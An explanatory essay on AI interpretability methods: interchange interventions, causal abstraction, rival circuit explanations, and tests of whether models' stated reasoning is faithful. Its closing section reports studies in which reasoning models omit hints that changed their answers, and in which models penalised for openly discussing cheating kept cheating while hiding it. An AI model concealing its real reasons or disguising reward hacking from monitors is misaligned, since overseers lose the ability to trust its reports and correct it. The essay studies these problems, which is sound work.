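We also think a certain group of neurons holds the subtotal. To check, we run the network on 4, 6 and 8 and record the activations of that group. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones. This is an *interchange intervention*. If we are right, the subtotal is now 10 instead of 3 and the network should output 13.

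| What the group of neurons holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The subtotal | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Only the second number | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

A classifier might read the subtotal from neurons that have no effect on the output. The swap would reveal this because the output would stay at 6. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the prediction. This rate is called *interchange-intervention accuracy*, and Asiaee (2026) describes it in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* as a graded measure of faithfulness.

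Networks rarely store one quantity in each neuron. For example, one neuron might hold twice the subtotal plus the third number, and another might hold the subtotal minus the third number. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the neurons would hold 9 and 0. Copying either neuron from another run would change both quantities. But the two neurons add up to three times the subtotal, so we can still recover the subtotal. To set it to 10 without changing the third number, we would change the neurons to 23 and 7.

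*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) allows researchers to translate a network's activations into new variables before looking for the steps of an algorithm. It describes a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example two matching pairs or two mismatched ones. No group of neurons corresponded neatly to "the first pair matches", but after a simple rotation of a layer's activations, the researchers could find a variable that did and swap its value.

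This test requires an explicit causal model, because without equations we could not predict 13 and compare it with the output. That supports the claim that explanations need a causal model for one kind of explanation, the kind that describes a network's inner steps in terms people can follow. Someone with no hypothesis could still make the swap and report that the output changed from 6 to 13. Like the clerk at the bank, she would have causal information but could not explain why the output was 13.

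### When any algorithm fits

If researchers may translate the activations before testing them, they need to say which translations are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, so the test can't show which algorithm the network uses. The most important assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer has some set of activations leading to each possible output. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be put in a list, which may be endless, and that the network's neurons can be matched to the order of the algorithm's steps.

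The result arises because, if a layer preserves everything about the input, a complicated enough translation can in effect recover the input, look up what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set activations that make the network produce that output. The match then comes from the translation, regardless of how the network works.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose between them. With a complicated translation, it matched small language models on 100% of swaps, even though the models were untrained and had random weights. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so these results are a stronger objection to the method than the theorem is.

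In the same paper, Sutter and colleagues fitted the translation using one set of names and found that it failed on another. A translation that identifies a variable the network really uses should also work for new names, so testing on new cases can expose some false matches. Geiger and colleagues likewise hold that questions about what a network computes are best explored together with generalisation and prediction.

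Another remedy is to allow only linear translations, like the one that recovered the subtotal. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the accuracy of linear translations followed the model's ability more closely as training went on. They find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear translations, and they advise using them only where there is reason to think the network stores information linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no language model trained on a large body of text that stores such a variable non-linearly, but they cite small networks that do. The restriction therefore depends on an assumption about how networks store information, which researchers have to make before they interpret any swaps.

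### Too many explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained tiny networks on tasks such as "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, and then whether only the second is.

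One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to try every possibility. They found 85 *circuits*, or parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would fit. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. The numbers grew quickly in larger networks, and the median network with five neurons per layer had about 910,000 circuit interpretations.

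All these explanations predict the same output for every input, so they would give a user the same input counterfactuals. They differ on the steps in between, just as the two banks made the same decisions with different checks. A log entry could show whether Maya's credit check had run. A network also records every step, but its activations have no labels, and the rival explanations label them differently. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the similar but more general point that even if a simple model and a network agree under matching interventions, that alone doesn't show where in the network each of the simple model's variables is.

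The counts probably overstate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network can hold the same information in two places, and then both explanations may be true. The finding that two different algorithms passed is harder to dismiss. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, up to four tasks, so larger models that use their neurons more efficiently may have less of this problem, though nobody has shown that they do. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

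If several explanations pass every test so far, Joshi and colleagues would say that researchers should claim only what those explanations have in common and look for a new kind of test to distinguish them. Similarly, a magnet can reveal that one of two iron filings is magnetised, even though they look and weigh the same.

### Judging interpretability by what it is good for

A more radical response is to stop asking which explanation is true. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose measurable tasks that would move them towards their ultimate goal and judge their methods by the results. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view, that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the system, even if another explanation would work equally well.

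Critics of interchange interventions worried that a swap might activate a dormant pathway, a route through the network that plays no part when it runs normally. The explanation would then describe something the network can do rather than what it did. Defenders replied, among other things, that their explanations still allowed people to predict and control the network. Both sides could be right, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

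Joshi and colleagues object that success on a chosen task matters only if it carries over to other situations. If several accounts of a network would explain the success, and some of them imply failure elsewhere, we can't predict from the success alone what will happen in those other situations. For example, researchers have edited facts stored in language models, but the old answer returned when someone rephrased the question.

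A pragmatist can reply that researchers should then test rephrased questions too. This is a good reply, and it means the two sides will often run the same experiments. But researchers can't test every situation in advance, and knowing why a method works is one of the few ways to predict where it will fail.

The pragmatic approach also doesn't address why a model made a particular decision. The bank might find a way to adjust its model's activations that makes its decisions fairer. This would be useful even if nobody understood it, but it wouldn't explain why the model refused last week's applicant.

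### When a model explains itself

Most people never see a model's activations. They ask the model why it gave an answer, and it writes a plausible explanation. The explanation is contrastive if they ask for a contrast, and nearly always selective. It may also be unrelated to what produced the answer, because the model learned to write explanations from text in which people explained their own decisions.

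We can test the stated reason without looking inside the model. Suppose the bank's model writes that it refused an applicant because of a gap in her employment. We delete the gap from the prompt and run the model many times. If the chance of a refusal stays at 60%, the gap probably wasn't the reason. It still might have been, because a low income could have led to a refusal once the gap was gone, as Maya's credit record would have. To check, we could also raise the income and see whether deleting the gap then changes the chance of a refusal.

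Beckers suggests asking a model how it would have answered an altered prompt, then running that prompt and comparing the result with the model's prediction. He credits Zahra Dehghanighobadi, Asja Fischer and Muhammad Bilal Zafar with the first evaluation, in 2025, of models on counterfactual explanations that the models generate themselves. They concluded that the models did rather poorly. Beckers considers their method sound only for models that run without randomness, but his account of counterfactuals allows the same test to compare probabilities instead of single answers.

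Another test adds a reason instead of removing one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the test shows that reasoning can look sensible and still leave out what changed the answer.

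This is good evidence about faithfulness because the researchers planted one cause of the answer themselves, so they knew about it without needing a causal model of the network. The test can't show whether a model's explanations include causes that nobody planted, which are usually the ones people want to know about.

Trying to solve the problem by training models to write better reasoning can backfire. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model heavily penalised for thinking openly about cheating learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. Google described a similar result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that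 the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought the training was working, and would have had to check what the model did to find out otherwise.
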